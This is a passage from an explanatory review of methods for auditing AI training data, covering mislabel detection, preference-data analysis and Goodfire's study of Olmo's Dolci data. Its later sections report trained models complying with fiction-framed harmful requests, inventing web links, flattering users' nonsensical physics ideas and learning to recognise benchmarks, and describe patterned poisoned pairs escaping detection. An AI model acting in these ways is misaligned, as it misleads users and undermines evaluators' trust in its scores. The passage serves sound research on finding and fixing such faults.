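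SAEs learn more consistent features when trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, 2 percent of features closely matched at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million, even though these SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another SAE would have the same features.

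Some properties may have no feature at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping each SAE feature close to its random starting direction. Names for these features predicted their activity with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs.

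The second result matters less to an auditor than to someone studying how models work internally, because a feature that reliably marks one kind of text is useful wherever it came from. The missing rare features are a more serious problem, because an auditor who finds no feature for an odd behaviour cannot conclude that the data does not contain it.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. They cite an earlier test on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the language model's internal numbers directly. This is unsurprising, since SAEs reconstruct those numbers imperfectly and so lose information. In discovery, an unreliable feature does less harm because the researcher can check the idea it suggests without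 using the SAE again. Teams in an auditing game, described later, used SAEs for this kind of discovery.

The argument fits the Tulu 3 case well. Once the researchers had the phrase "I hope it is correct", anyone could count it exactly with a suffix array, without relying on the feature or its name. These checks catch false leads but not missed ones, such as a rare pattern that the SAE never learned to represent.

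## Finding mislabelled examples

A map or summary of the text alone does not show whether the labels are right. Suppose annotators sort prompts into "harmful" and "harmless", and one of them marks "How do I kill a Python process?" as harmful by mistake. If most of the other labels are right, a model trained on them will learn that programming questions are harmless, and it will give the "harmful" label a low probability for this prompt.

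Nearly all methods for finding wrong labels rank examples by how strongly the given label conflicts with a model's prediction or with the labels of similar examples. A person then reads down from the top of the list and decides whether each label is wrong, because the model makes mistakes too.

### Counting given and true labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many examples with each given label really belong to each class. A model can memorise wrong labels during training, so they split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. They then calculate a threshold for each class j:

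t(j) = average predicted probability of j among the examples labelled j

An example counts as truly belonging to class j if its predicted probability of j is at least t(j). If it passes several thresholds, the most probable class wins. Here is the calculation for six invented prompts:

| Prompt | Given label | Probability of "harmful" | Probability of "harmless" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
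| Write a program that steals passwords | harmful | 0.95 | 0.05 | harmful |
| How do I break into my neighbour's house? | harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 | harmful |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmful | 0.15 | 0.85 | harmless |
| How do I bake bread? | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | harmless |
| Help me forge a doctor's signature | harmless | 0.80 | 0.20 | harmful |
| Which painkillers are dangerous together? | harmless | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

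The thresholds are 0.67 for "harmful" and 0.55 for "harmless". The method flags the Python and forgery prompts, and leaves out the painkiller prompt because it passes neither threshold. To estimate the joint distribution of given and true labels, it scales up the counts to cover examples it left out:

share(i, j) = (examples labelled i and counted as j / all counted examples labelled i) × (examples labelled i / all examples)

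One of the three prompts labelled harmful counts as harmless, which adds 1/3 × 3/6, or 17 percent, to the estimated error rate. One of the two counted prompts labelled harmless counts as harmful, which adds 1/2 × 3/6, or 25 percent. The estimated error rate is therefore 42 percent. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class, because that class's threshold rises too.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. This is reasonable for photographs of leopards, which people often mistake for jaguars, but less so for text, where a sarcastic review is harder to label than a plain one.

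In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers changed 20 percent of the labels. The standard version of the method found 86 percent of the wrong labels with a precision of 67 percent. Real datasets usually have fewer errors, which lowers precision. If the method wrongly flagged the same share of correct labels in a dataset where 1 percent of labels were wrong, its precision would be about 8 percent. However, a model trained on cleaner labels should wrongly flag fewer of them.

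Results on real errors are better. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets and had five people check each flagged example. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. The share was higher in the three text datasets: 82 of 93 in a set of newsgroup posts, 725 of 1,310 in the IMDB film reviews, and 732 of a sample of 1,000 in Amazon product reviews. The 725 errors are 2.9 percent of the IMDB set, so 1,310 reviews chosen at random would have contained about 38 of them. Nobody checked the unflagged reviews, so the recall is unknown.

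The method's mistakes depend partly on the model it uses. For the Amazon reviews, the 2019 paper used a simple classifier that averages word embeddings. The classifier did not detect sarcasm, so the method flagged as mislabelled a one-star review that called more generic R&B "just what the world needs".

### Following labels through training

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead track how a model's predictions change as it trains. The model goes through the data several times, and each pass is an epoch. After every epoch e, they record p(e), the probability that the model gives to an example's given label. Over E epochs, they calculate:

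confidence = sum of p(e) / E

variability = √(sum of (p(e) − confidence)² / E)

The table shows three of the prompts above with invented probabilities for four epochs.

| Prompt and given label | p(1) to p(4) | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? (harmless) | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Which painkillers are dangerous together? (harmless) | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
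| How do I kill a Python process? (harmful) | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map whose axes both have a definite meaning, unlike those of a t-SNE map. Most examples are "easy to learn", with high confidence and low variability. Those with high variability are "ambiguous". Those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", and mislabelled examples tend to be in this group. One comes from WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. It contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting, but is labelled with Amy as the careless one.

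To test the idea, the team reversed 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande and retrained the model. A simple classifier given only the confidence scores then separated the reversed labels from the untouched ones perfectly. The team applied this classifier to the original labels, and two of them relabelled samples without seeing the given labels. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, 76 percent of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4 percent of the unflagged ones. The figures for WinoGrande were 67 and 13 percent.

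These figures suggest that the classifier missed most of the real problems. It flagged about 15,000 of the 500,000 SNLI examples. About 11,400 of those would be faulty, as would 19,400 (4 percent) of the other 485,000, which puts recall at roughly 37 percent. In WinoGrande it flagged only 31 of 40,000 examples, so it missed nearly all the faulty ones. Both estimates are rough because they rest on about 50 unflagged examples per dataset, and they count ambiguous examples as faults. Even so, the classifier did far worse than on planted errors, where its score was perfect. The team had planted those errors by reversing labels only on easy examples, where a wrong label stands out, whereas people mostly make mistakes on hard ones.

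Deleting every hard example would also be a mistake. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, and it scored 87.2 percent on a related test from another source, compared with 86.0 percent for a model trained on everything. Difficult examples with correct labels are evidently valuable, so someone has to read the list to separate them from the mislabelled ones.

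### Tools for correcting labels

Visual tools let people judge many suspicious labels together. Xiang, Ye and colleagues present one such tool, DataDebugger, in *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data*. It draws a t-SNE map that shows each item as a dot coloured by its label. It scores every item by the share of its nearest neighbours that have a different label, so an item with eight such neighbours out of ten scores 0.8. On a large dataset the top-level map shows only a sample that favours high-scoring items, because suspicious items might otherwise not appear.

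The user checks some items and marks them as trusted. An algorithm then looks for a small set of label changes that would make a model trained on the changed labels predict the trusted labels correctly. If the user confirms that a few garments labelled "knitwear" are really sweaters, the algorithm may relabel hundreds of similar pictures. This can correct a whole region of the map where every item has the same wrong label and the neighbour score is zero as a result. It can also spread a user's mistake to items nobody has looked at. DataDebugger keeps a history of corrections, so users can return to an earlier version.

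LabelInspect uses information about the people who did the labelling. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes its three linked displays, which show the classes that labellers confuse, the uncertain examples and the unreliable labellers. An expert checks some of these, and the tool then recommends others to check. It needs a record of who gave each label, which many published datasets lack.

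Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2020), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, tested their tool with users. It groups examples by given and predicted label, and puts the largest groups of disagreements first. Within a group, it scores each example as:

(highest predicted probability + 1 − probability of the given label) / 2

The Python prompt would score (0.85 + 1 − 0.15) / 2, or 0.85. The user can select a whole group on a UMAP projection and relabel it at once.

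Ten participants, only two of whom had experience with neural networks, used the tool on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. The researchers had planted 3,330 wrong labels and five duplicate images. The tool showed participants only the roughly 4,000 images on which the classifier disagreed with the label. In 15 minutes, they changed 2,902 labels on average, about 27 of them wrongly, and reduced the number of wrong labels by 86 percent to 477. Some of the changes counted as wrong corrected real errors in MNIST. All participants found all five duplicates.

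Those are impressive results for 15 minutes, but the errors were of a kind that suited the tool. All but five of the wrong labels belonged to five large groups, such as 1,400 nines labelled as sixes. A participant could have missed the other five, which were isolated mistakes, without visibly changing the average. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool. Participants changed more than three labels a second, which is possible only because people can recognise a digit at a glance and relabel whole groups. By comparison, reading 4,000 chatbot responses at 30 seconds each would take 33 hours.

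Most studies of visual tools for label correction have used image datasets, usually small ones. DataDebugger's evaluation used 10,000 images of digits and 37,497 of clothes. These tools also assume a short, fixed list of classes. Bäuerle and colleagues tested theirs on datasets with up to about 20 classes, and note that their display becomes unwieldy with many more.

Correcting every label may not be worth the effort. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation-Based Approach for Quantifying the Impact of Interactive Label Correction*, simulated users correcting labels without mistakes on pictures of clothes and 12,000 news articles. Each additional tenth of the wrong labels the users corrected improved the trained classifier less than the previous tenth. In about 3 to 6 percent of trials, correction slightly reduced accuracy, mostly when no more than a tenth of the labels had been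 wrong. These results are a reason to stop early if the aim is average accuracy, but a weaker one if the remaining errors include a few dozen that teach a model to help with something dangerous.

### Wrong answers and reversed preferences

Fine-tuning examples usually have a written response instead of a label from a fixed list. A low model probability for that response doesn't reliably show that it is wrong, because a correct answer in unusual wording can also have a low probability. If the question has a short, definite answer, an auditor can have a model solve it several times and compare the results with the dataset. If the dataset gives 15 percent of 80 as 14 and nine of ten attempts give 12, the example goes near the top of the list for review. This method fails when the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the dataset, and it doesn't work for essays or personal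 advice, which have no single answer to compare.

Preference pairs fit the earlier methods better, since there are only two possible labels. A reward model, which gives each response a score r, can supply the probability that the chosen response is better:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If a reward model scores the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 3, it assigns the recorded preference a probability of 0.12, and the auditor should check whether someone reversed the pair. But a reward model also learns the labellers' habits, so if they usually preferred the longer response, it may wrongly flag pairs in which they chose a short, correct one.

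*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts dataset cartography to preference data. The method scores every response to a prompt with an LLM judge, a reward model, or a measure of similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o. The map plots each prompt's average score against the variance of its scores, and its main use is to select training data. In one experiment, a model trained on the third of the data with high averages and low variance won 25 percent of comparisons on a chatbot benchmark, against 18 percent for a model trained on all the data. With DPO as the training method, however, training on all the data worked slightly better.

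To find doubtful labels, the team compares the dataset's ratings y with their own scores s for the same responses:

agreement = sum of (s × y) / (√(sum of s²) × √(sum of y²))

One prompt in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated, asks who sings a song in a film and demands only the name. The second of four responses gives just the correct name, LaVern Baker, while the others add irrelevant text or name somebody else. GPT-4 rated the responses 3.25, 2.75, 3.0 and 2.5, so the correct response came third. The similarity scores were 0.22, 1.0, 0.08 and 0.11, and the agreement was 0.67.

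However, the formula can miss an obvious reversal. Suppose the dataset rates two good responses 4 and 5, but their scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The agreement is still 0.99 because it mostly reflects how evenly the scores are spread. An auditor looking for reversed pairs would do better to compare the order directly.

Lee and colleagues tested the measure by training models on the 1 percent of UltraFeedback with the highest agreement and the 1 percent with the lowest. With DPO, the high-agreement model won 30.3 percent of comparisons against GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, and the low-agreement model won 25.6 percent. Replacing the low-agreement labels with ones based on the team's own scores raised the low-agreement model's win rate to 28.8 percent. With another training method, the low-agreement data did slightly better on the same benchmark, and replacing its labels made the result worse. These mixed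 results are weak evidence that the flagged labels were wrong. The evidence is also indirect, because it comes from benchmark results and not from people rechecking the labels.

The method is cheap, though. The team says a reference score costs about half a cent, compared with 67 cents for a human preference label. Scoring all 259,922 pairs in Dolci Instruct DPO would cost roughly $1,300, and a person could read the most doubtful 1 percent in about 22 hours.

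Deliberately reversed labels are harder to find if they follow a pattern. Reversed labels on 250 pairs about unrelated subjects each conflict with the rest of the data. But if all 250 pairs mention the same product, a model can learn that responses praising the product are preferred, and it will then predict the reversed labels with confidence. Training on some parts of the data and checking the others does not help, because every training set will contain most of the 250.

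### When the label is a matter of opinion

All these methods treat a disagreement as a possible error, but some disagreements are legitimate differences of opinion. Of the 725 IMDB labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong in their 2021 study, 552 had no majority among the five checkers for any answer, and 173 had a majority for the opposite label. Of the 732 Amazon errors, 430 had no majority. The researchers did not force a correction in such cases, and they excluded examples without a clear right answer from their analysis of image benchmarks.

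Low confidence in dataset cartography is ambiguous in the same way. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared it with five people's judgements of each SNLI example and found that they often disagreed about low-confidence examples. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used a version of CIFAR-10 that keeps the distribution of human labels, and found that the errors people recognised did not match those identified by confident learning.

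This matters most for safety and value judgements. Suppose five people decide whether an assistant should explain safer ways to take an illegal drug. Three think it should, because the advice may save a life, and two think it should refuse. A model trained on many such majority decisions will rank the minority's labels as the most likely to be wrong. An auditor who changes them to match the majority will make the dataset look more consistent, but will also remove a real moral disagreement. If the minority mostly share a religion or a profession, these changes will remove that group's view from the whole dataset.

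One option is to store all five raters' decisions and show the auditor "three to two" beside the prompt instead of a single label. She could also look at how each rater judged similar prompts. Someone who marks one recipe as harmful has probably clicked the wrong button, while someone who marks every prompt about drugs as harmful is applying a different standard. A tool like LabelInspect could display this, as long as the auditor does not assume that an unusual rater is unreliable. Asking the same person again a week later would also help, since raters usually repeat their opinions but not their slips.

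Collecting five human judgements per pair costs about five times as much as collecting one, and many datasets have no human judgements to keep. A rule produced the labels in Dolci Think DPO, and GPT-4 produced those in UltraFeedback. Adding more LLM judges would not replace human annotators, because models trained on similar data can favour the same responses. Even when every judgement is recorded, standard DPO needs one chosen response per pair, so the developer still has to drop the pairs that divided annotators, follow the majority or write a policy for them. With the full record, anyone who audits the data later can see which judgements that decision overruled.

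## Reading preference data for what it rewards

A preference dataset can have sensible labels throughout and still train a model to do something its developer does not want. In one pair from Community Alignment, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. One response suggests a classic black tuxedo, and the other recommends renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. The annotator reasonably chose the tuxedo, since the user had asked about style. Annotators made similar choices for prompts about building a website and the growth of remote work.

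In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that, across this dataset, emphasising sustainability makes a response 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. About 75 percent of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. The team thinks sustainability was irrelevant to these conversations. But a model trained on the pairs could learn to avoid the subject even when it matters to the user.

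An auditor reading the pairs one at a time would probably approve every label. Weaker patterns are even harder to notice. Suppose the longer response wins 57 percent of the time in a dataset where length should not matter. It will win about 11 of 20 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. The auditor would need about 200 pairs to estimate the rate to within 7 percentage points, and she would first have to think of checking length. Researchers therefore use software to compare all the pairs and list the traits correlated with winning, and a person decides which are unwanted.

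### Finding traits that predict the choice

WIMHF, the method of Movva and colleagues, embeds the two responses and subtracts one embedding from the other. This largely cancels whatever the responses have in common, such as their subject. An SAE then represents the difference with a few active features, four per pair on average. The SAE has only 32 features in total, compared with 65,536 in the one Jiang and colleagues used, because answers to the same prompt tend to differ in a limited number of ways. The features are signed, so a positive value for "uses emojis" means response A has more emojis, and a negative value means B does.

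Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature has a high value and names the feature. A second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each fits the name better. The team keeps the name only if these marks clearly correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 names pass.

The last step is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. It estimates how much each feature affects the choice:

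probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × z + γ × x)))

Here z is the feature's value in standard deviations and x is the difference in length between the responses. The regression finds the α, β and γ that best fit the labels. Annotators often prefer longer responses, so without x, any feature common in long responses would seem to matter.

In Community Alignment, the feature "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" has a β of −0.37. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds of winning by exp(−0.37), or 0.69, which lowers an even chance to 41 percent. The full effect is larger because the feature is zero in 84 percent of pairs and, when active, is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. If response A has the list and response B the prose, the standardized value is about −2.5 and A wins about 72 percent of the time. If they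 swap formats, the value is about 2.5 and A wins about 28 percent of the time, a drop of 44 points. The team estimates the drop at 48 points.

The average hides some disagreement among annotators. Movva and colleagues also estimated β for individual annotators and concluded that about 18 percent of them prefer prose to lists.

### What seven datasets reward

The team applied WIMHF to seven widely used datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the method can't replace checking labels. The table gives some of the results as changes in a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

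| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
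| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that break content guidelines | +10 |

The datasets contradict each other on safety. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF vote against harmful compliance. Developers often mix such datasets, so the model may receive opposite signals about the same behaviour. An auditor who read only the combined file might find no clear preference.

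A dataset can reward only traits that differ between the responses in a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but they generated the responses differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in whether they engage with a subject such as abortion or decline to discuss it. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for four answers with diverse values, and differ more in what they recommend. Finding these differences requires no labels, so a developer could check for them before paying annotators.

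Movva and colleagues examined why refusals were disliked on Chatbot Arena by reading the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They found that refusals of toxic requests had lost to responses that complied. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Scores on other skills, such as mathematics, did not change significantly.

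This small correction brings a large improvement, but swapping labels in bulk also overrules some defensible votes. In one of the strongest examples, the user asked for a comic script about a cartoon character with indigestion. One model wrote it, and the other refused. Many people would call the script tasteless but not unsafe. An auditor who wanted to remove only dangerous compliance would have to read the 1,000 pairs first, which would take about eight hours at 30 seconds each.

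WIMHF's list of features is also incomplete. On average, the features account for 67 percent of a reward model's advantage over guessing, ranging from 93 percent for Chatbot Arena to only 30 percent for HH-RLHF. Most of what a model could learn from HH-RLHF is therefore not on the list. With only 32 features per dataset, rare patterns are unlikely to have their own feature. The rarest named feature in any of the seven datasets occurs in about 1 percent of pairs, while 250 poisoned pairs would make up about 0.1 percent of Dolci Instruct DPO.

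### Stating the rewards as principles

Another approach is to have a language model propose reasons for the choices directly. In constitutional AI, a language model labels pairs by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers the principles from the labels.

For each pair, a language model suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each rule to the pairs, voting for response A, response B or "not relevant". A rule that matches 60 labels and contradicts 30 has a net score of 30, and the rules with the highest scores become the constitution. By default, the method discards any rule relevant to less than 10 percent of the pairs, so it is suited to finding broad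 tendencies and will miss small groups of odd examples.

To test whether a language model was simply proposing its own tastes as principles, the researchers reversed all the labels in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with only 27 percent of the reversed labels when it judged by its own standards. When it followed a constitution of principles derived from 65 other reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent. The principles therefore contained information about the labels, although GPT-4o still disagreed with about a third of them.

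The team also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that suggested a bias, and tested these on about 13,000 pairs. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 percent of the choices on Chatbot Arena and 58 percent in PRISM. Selecting the one that emphasises neutrality over information matched 58 percent of the relevant choices in PRISM but 41 percent on Chatbot Arena.

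Written principles are easy to discuss with people who do not know what an SAE is, but they can sound more certain than they are. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle may match the labels without being the annotators' reason, and that several constitutions may fit the labels equally well. If annotators prefer long answers because these contain more facts, "select the longer response" and "select the more informative response" could both score highly. An auditor can try to separate the two by looking at pairs in which the shorter response has more information.

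Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's ten leading traits per dataset. Of WIMHF's 50 traits, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI's principles also missed the votes for unsafe responses on Chatbot Arena. The team acknowledges that the methods find different things. WIMHF's traits are more specific, while the principles tend to be general, such as answering the question directly.

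Feedback Forensics, a free toolkit and web app, measures each trait separately. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compiled a list of traits by hand, and users can add their own or generate more with Inverse Constitutional AI. An LLM judge marks which response in each pair shows a trait more. The toolkit then calculates:

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one response over the other. Kappa measures how well those picks agree with the human choices, corrected for chance agreement. Suppose the judge finds a difference in formatting in half of the pairs, and people choose the more heavily formatted response in 67 percent of those. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.34, and the strength is 0.50 × 0.34, or 0.17.

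On 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. On another dataset, MultiPref, the strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for human experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. This may be because non-experts and language models rely more on simple cues. If so, a developer who replaces expert labels with cheaper ones may also increase the reward for long answers.

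### Predicting what training will change

A pattern in the labels matters only if the model learns it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the scale of a real training run. It analysed 259,842 pairs from Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3, and predicted how training on them would change a model. The team works at Goodfire, whose SAE Jiang and colleagues used.

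The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations. Single SAE features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour; bold text, for example, may have one feature in Markdown and another in LaTeX. The researchers therefore grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 concepts.

The analysis then looks for places where a concept is unusually common on one side of the pairs. It first sorts the pairs into topics according to which concepts appear in either response. A refusal counts the same here whether annotators chose it or rejected it, so the sorting does not build in the answer. For each pair, every feature in a concept then scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for the concept is the average over its features.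 Finally, for each topic and concept, the software calculates:

Δ = average score inside the topic − average score in all other pairs

Suppose the refusal concept averages −0.30 in pairs about crime fiction and −0.02 elsewhere. Δ is then −0.28, which suggests that training will weaken refusals specifically for crime fiction. Chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind, and subtracting the average elsewhere helps correct for this. The software also splits the data in half and keeps a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves.

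A second analysis groups prompts with similar features and calculates which concepts are more common in the chosen responses to each group than in those to other prompts. Unlike a count of refusals over the whole dataset, this can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

A public explorer shows the results in two linked UMAP maps, one of the data and one of the concepts. Clicking on a topic brings up example pairs, a short description written by a language model, and the concepts most strongly associated with the chosen or rejected responses. Users can also start from a concept and see in which topics annotators favour it. A ranked list gives the strongest combinations of topic and concept, with a tick next to those that pass the split-half check. Goodfire advises users to treat the significance scores only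 as a ranking, because they are inflated. The groups are based on the features' activity rather than positions on the maps, so UMAP's distortions affect only the display.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues used DPO to train the model on the pairs. They had it answer prompts from Dolci before and after training, and measured how much each concept changed. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For the analysis that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58.

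An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it applies to average changes in concepts across Dolci's own prompts, measured with the same SAE that made the predictions, so it does not mean that the tool predicts 90 percent of a model's faults. The lower figure is more relevant to an auditor looking for rare problems, because groups of prompts often contain only about 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 pairs. As on a map, a planted group of that size could appear in the ranking only if its prompts had something in common.

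### What turned up in Dolci

The most serious finding concerned safety. Dolci includes pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complies, and the rejected response refuses. Goodfire's own announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, quotes one set in "Cyberia", a world without real-world ethics, where the user asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer. The model refused to help a supposed thriller writer describe an illegal handgun modification before DPO, but tried to comply afterward.

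The effect appeared in all four models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was trained on Tulu 3's preference data instead of Dolci. Training also had the benefit of making the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer who looked only at overall helpfulness could have seen the drop in refusals as an improvement.

The other findings were more specific:

- **Invented links.** After DPO, the model gave many more web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. The researchers inspected them and found that almost all were made up.
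- **Flattery about physics.** The model began praising users who sent profound-sounding but nonsensical ideas about physics. General tests of flattery had shown little change, so they would not have revealed this.
- **Fan fiction about fish.** In one group of prompts, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones politely decline. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.
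- **Recognising tests.** The model became better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which could make its scores on that benchmark less trustworthy.

The team tried several ways to stop the model learning these behaviours. The simplest is to remove the pairs responsible. Another, called reward shaping, changes the training signal:

new reward = reward − λ × concept score

If a response has a reward of 3 and a flattery score of 2, setting λ to 0.5 lowers its reward to 2. Reversing the sign of λ encourages a concept instead. Encouraging refusals of harmful requests this way worked most consistently across the four models and kept much of DPO's improvement to their general abilities.

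The interventions were less successful on the narrower faults. They reduced invented links, but not to the level before DPO. The average reductions in physics flattery, fan fiction and test recognition were not statistically reliable. The researchers had removed matching pairs for the fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model more willing to write the stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. Cleaning one stage of training may therefore achieve little if an earlier stage contains the same material.

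Correcting one trait can also change related ones. When the team tried to stop the model learning to overuse one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually made less use of other kinds too, such as tables and emojis. That may be welcome for formatting, but a correction aimed at flattery could also make a model less polite.

### The goblin test and other evidence

The team also added a fault on purpose, rewriting 5 percent of the training data so that the responses mentioned goblins, a reference to OpenAI models that had developed this habit by accident. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, including those to unrelated questions. All four interventions the team tried substantially reduced these mentions.

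Goodfire says the test showed its pipeline can both find and fix a known fault, but the test is better evidence for fixing than for finding. The researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of goblin text, so they already knew what to look for. There would also be about 13,000 planted pairs, which a simple search for the word "goblin" would have found. A harder test would be to plant a few hundred pairs with a subtler trait and give the dataset to people who did not know about the trait.

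Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers, and its announcement includes an early-access sign-up. The announcement is also more optimistic than the paper in places. In it, Goodfire reports a performance gain on the corrected data similar to that of ordinary DPO, while Bhalla and colleagues write that they retained much of the gain. However, Goodfire also acknowledges that invented links and physics flattery were only partly fixed, and anyone can look up the faulty pairs in the explorer.

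In its own account of the work, Ai2 (2026), which made Dolci, accepts that training on Dolci made its model more likely to comply with harmful requests, partly because the preferred response in some pairs complied. Ai2 also notes that researchers routinely test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they would probably have noticed that problem eventually, but few would think to test for stories about dying fish. The account offers an informed view but no new measurements, since it relies on Goodfire's experiments, and it also promotes the open release of training data.

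*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, provides more independent support. It measured which values Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed at each stage of its training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO, which fits what Goodfire found.

They then tried to predict the changes during DPO from the preference data alone. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They took the dot product of this difference with a direction representing each value. The dot product is large and positive when the two directions agree, so they expected the values with the largest dot products to strengthen most. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the two rankings are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

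However, Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often, and they think their method was probably detecting just that. If refusals express several values, such as caution and respect for the law, then a drop in refusals will weaken them all. The correlation may therefore reflect one correct prediction more than many separate ones.

Comparing chosen and rejected responses also doesn't show how the model would have answered on its own. Suppose the rejected response gives full instructions for a crime and the chosen one gives only half of them. The chosen response is safer, but if the model would normally have refused, training on such pairs could still make it less safe, because both responses are worse than a refusal. An auditor can check for this by having the model answer a sample of the prompts before it is trained on the pairs, then reading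 each answer beside the corresponding pair.

### What the software found and what people judged

The software mainly helped by reducing the amount of reading. At 30 seconds per pair, one person would need about 2,165 hours to read Dolci's 259,842 pairs, which is more than a year of full-time work. Reading ten pairs for each of the 814 concepts would take about 68 hours. The software also compared thousands of combinations of topic and concept, which no reader could do from memory, and it found the fish stories without anyone having to think of looking for them.

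People still had to recognise the faults. The statistics showed only that responses with more links were winning, which looks like a sign of helpfulness. Researchers saw the problem when they inspected the links. The sustainability coefficient alone might have suggested that annotators disliked environmentalism, but reading the pairs gave a more plausible explanation. On Chatbot Arena, the regression measured how much voters disliked refusals, but the researchers judged this to be a safety problem and not a legitimate preference for fewer restrictions.

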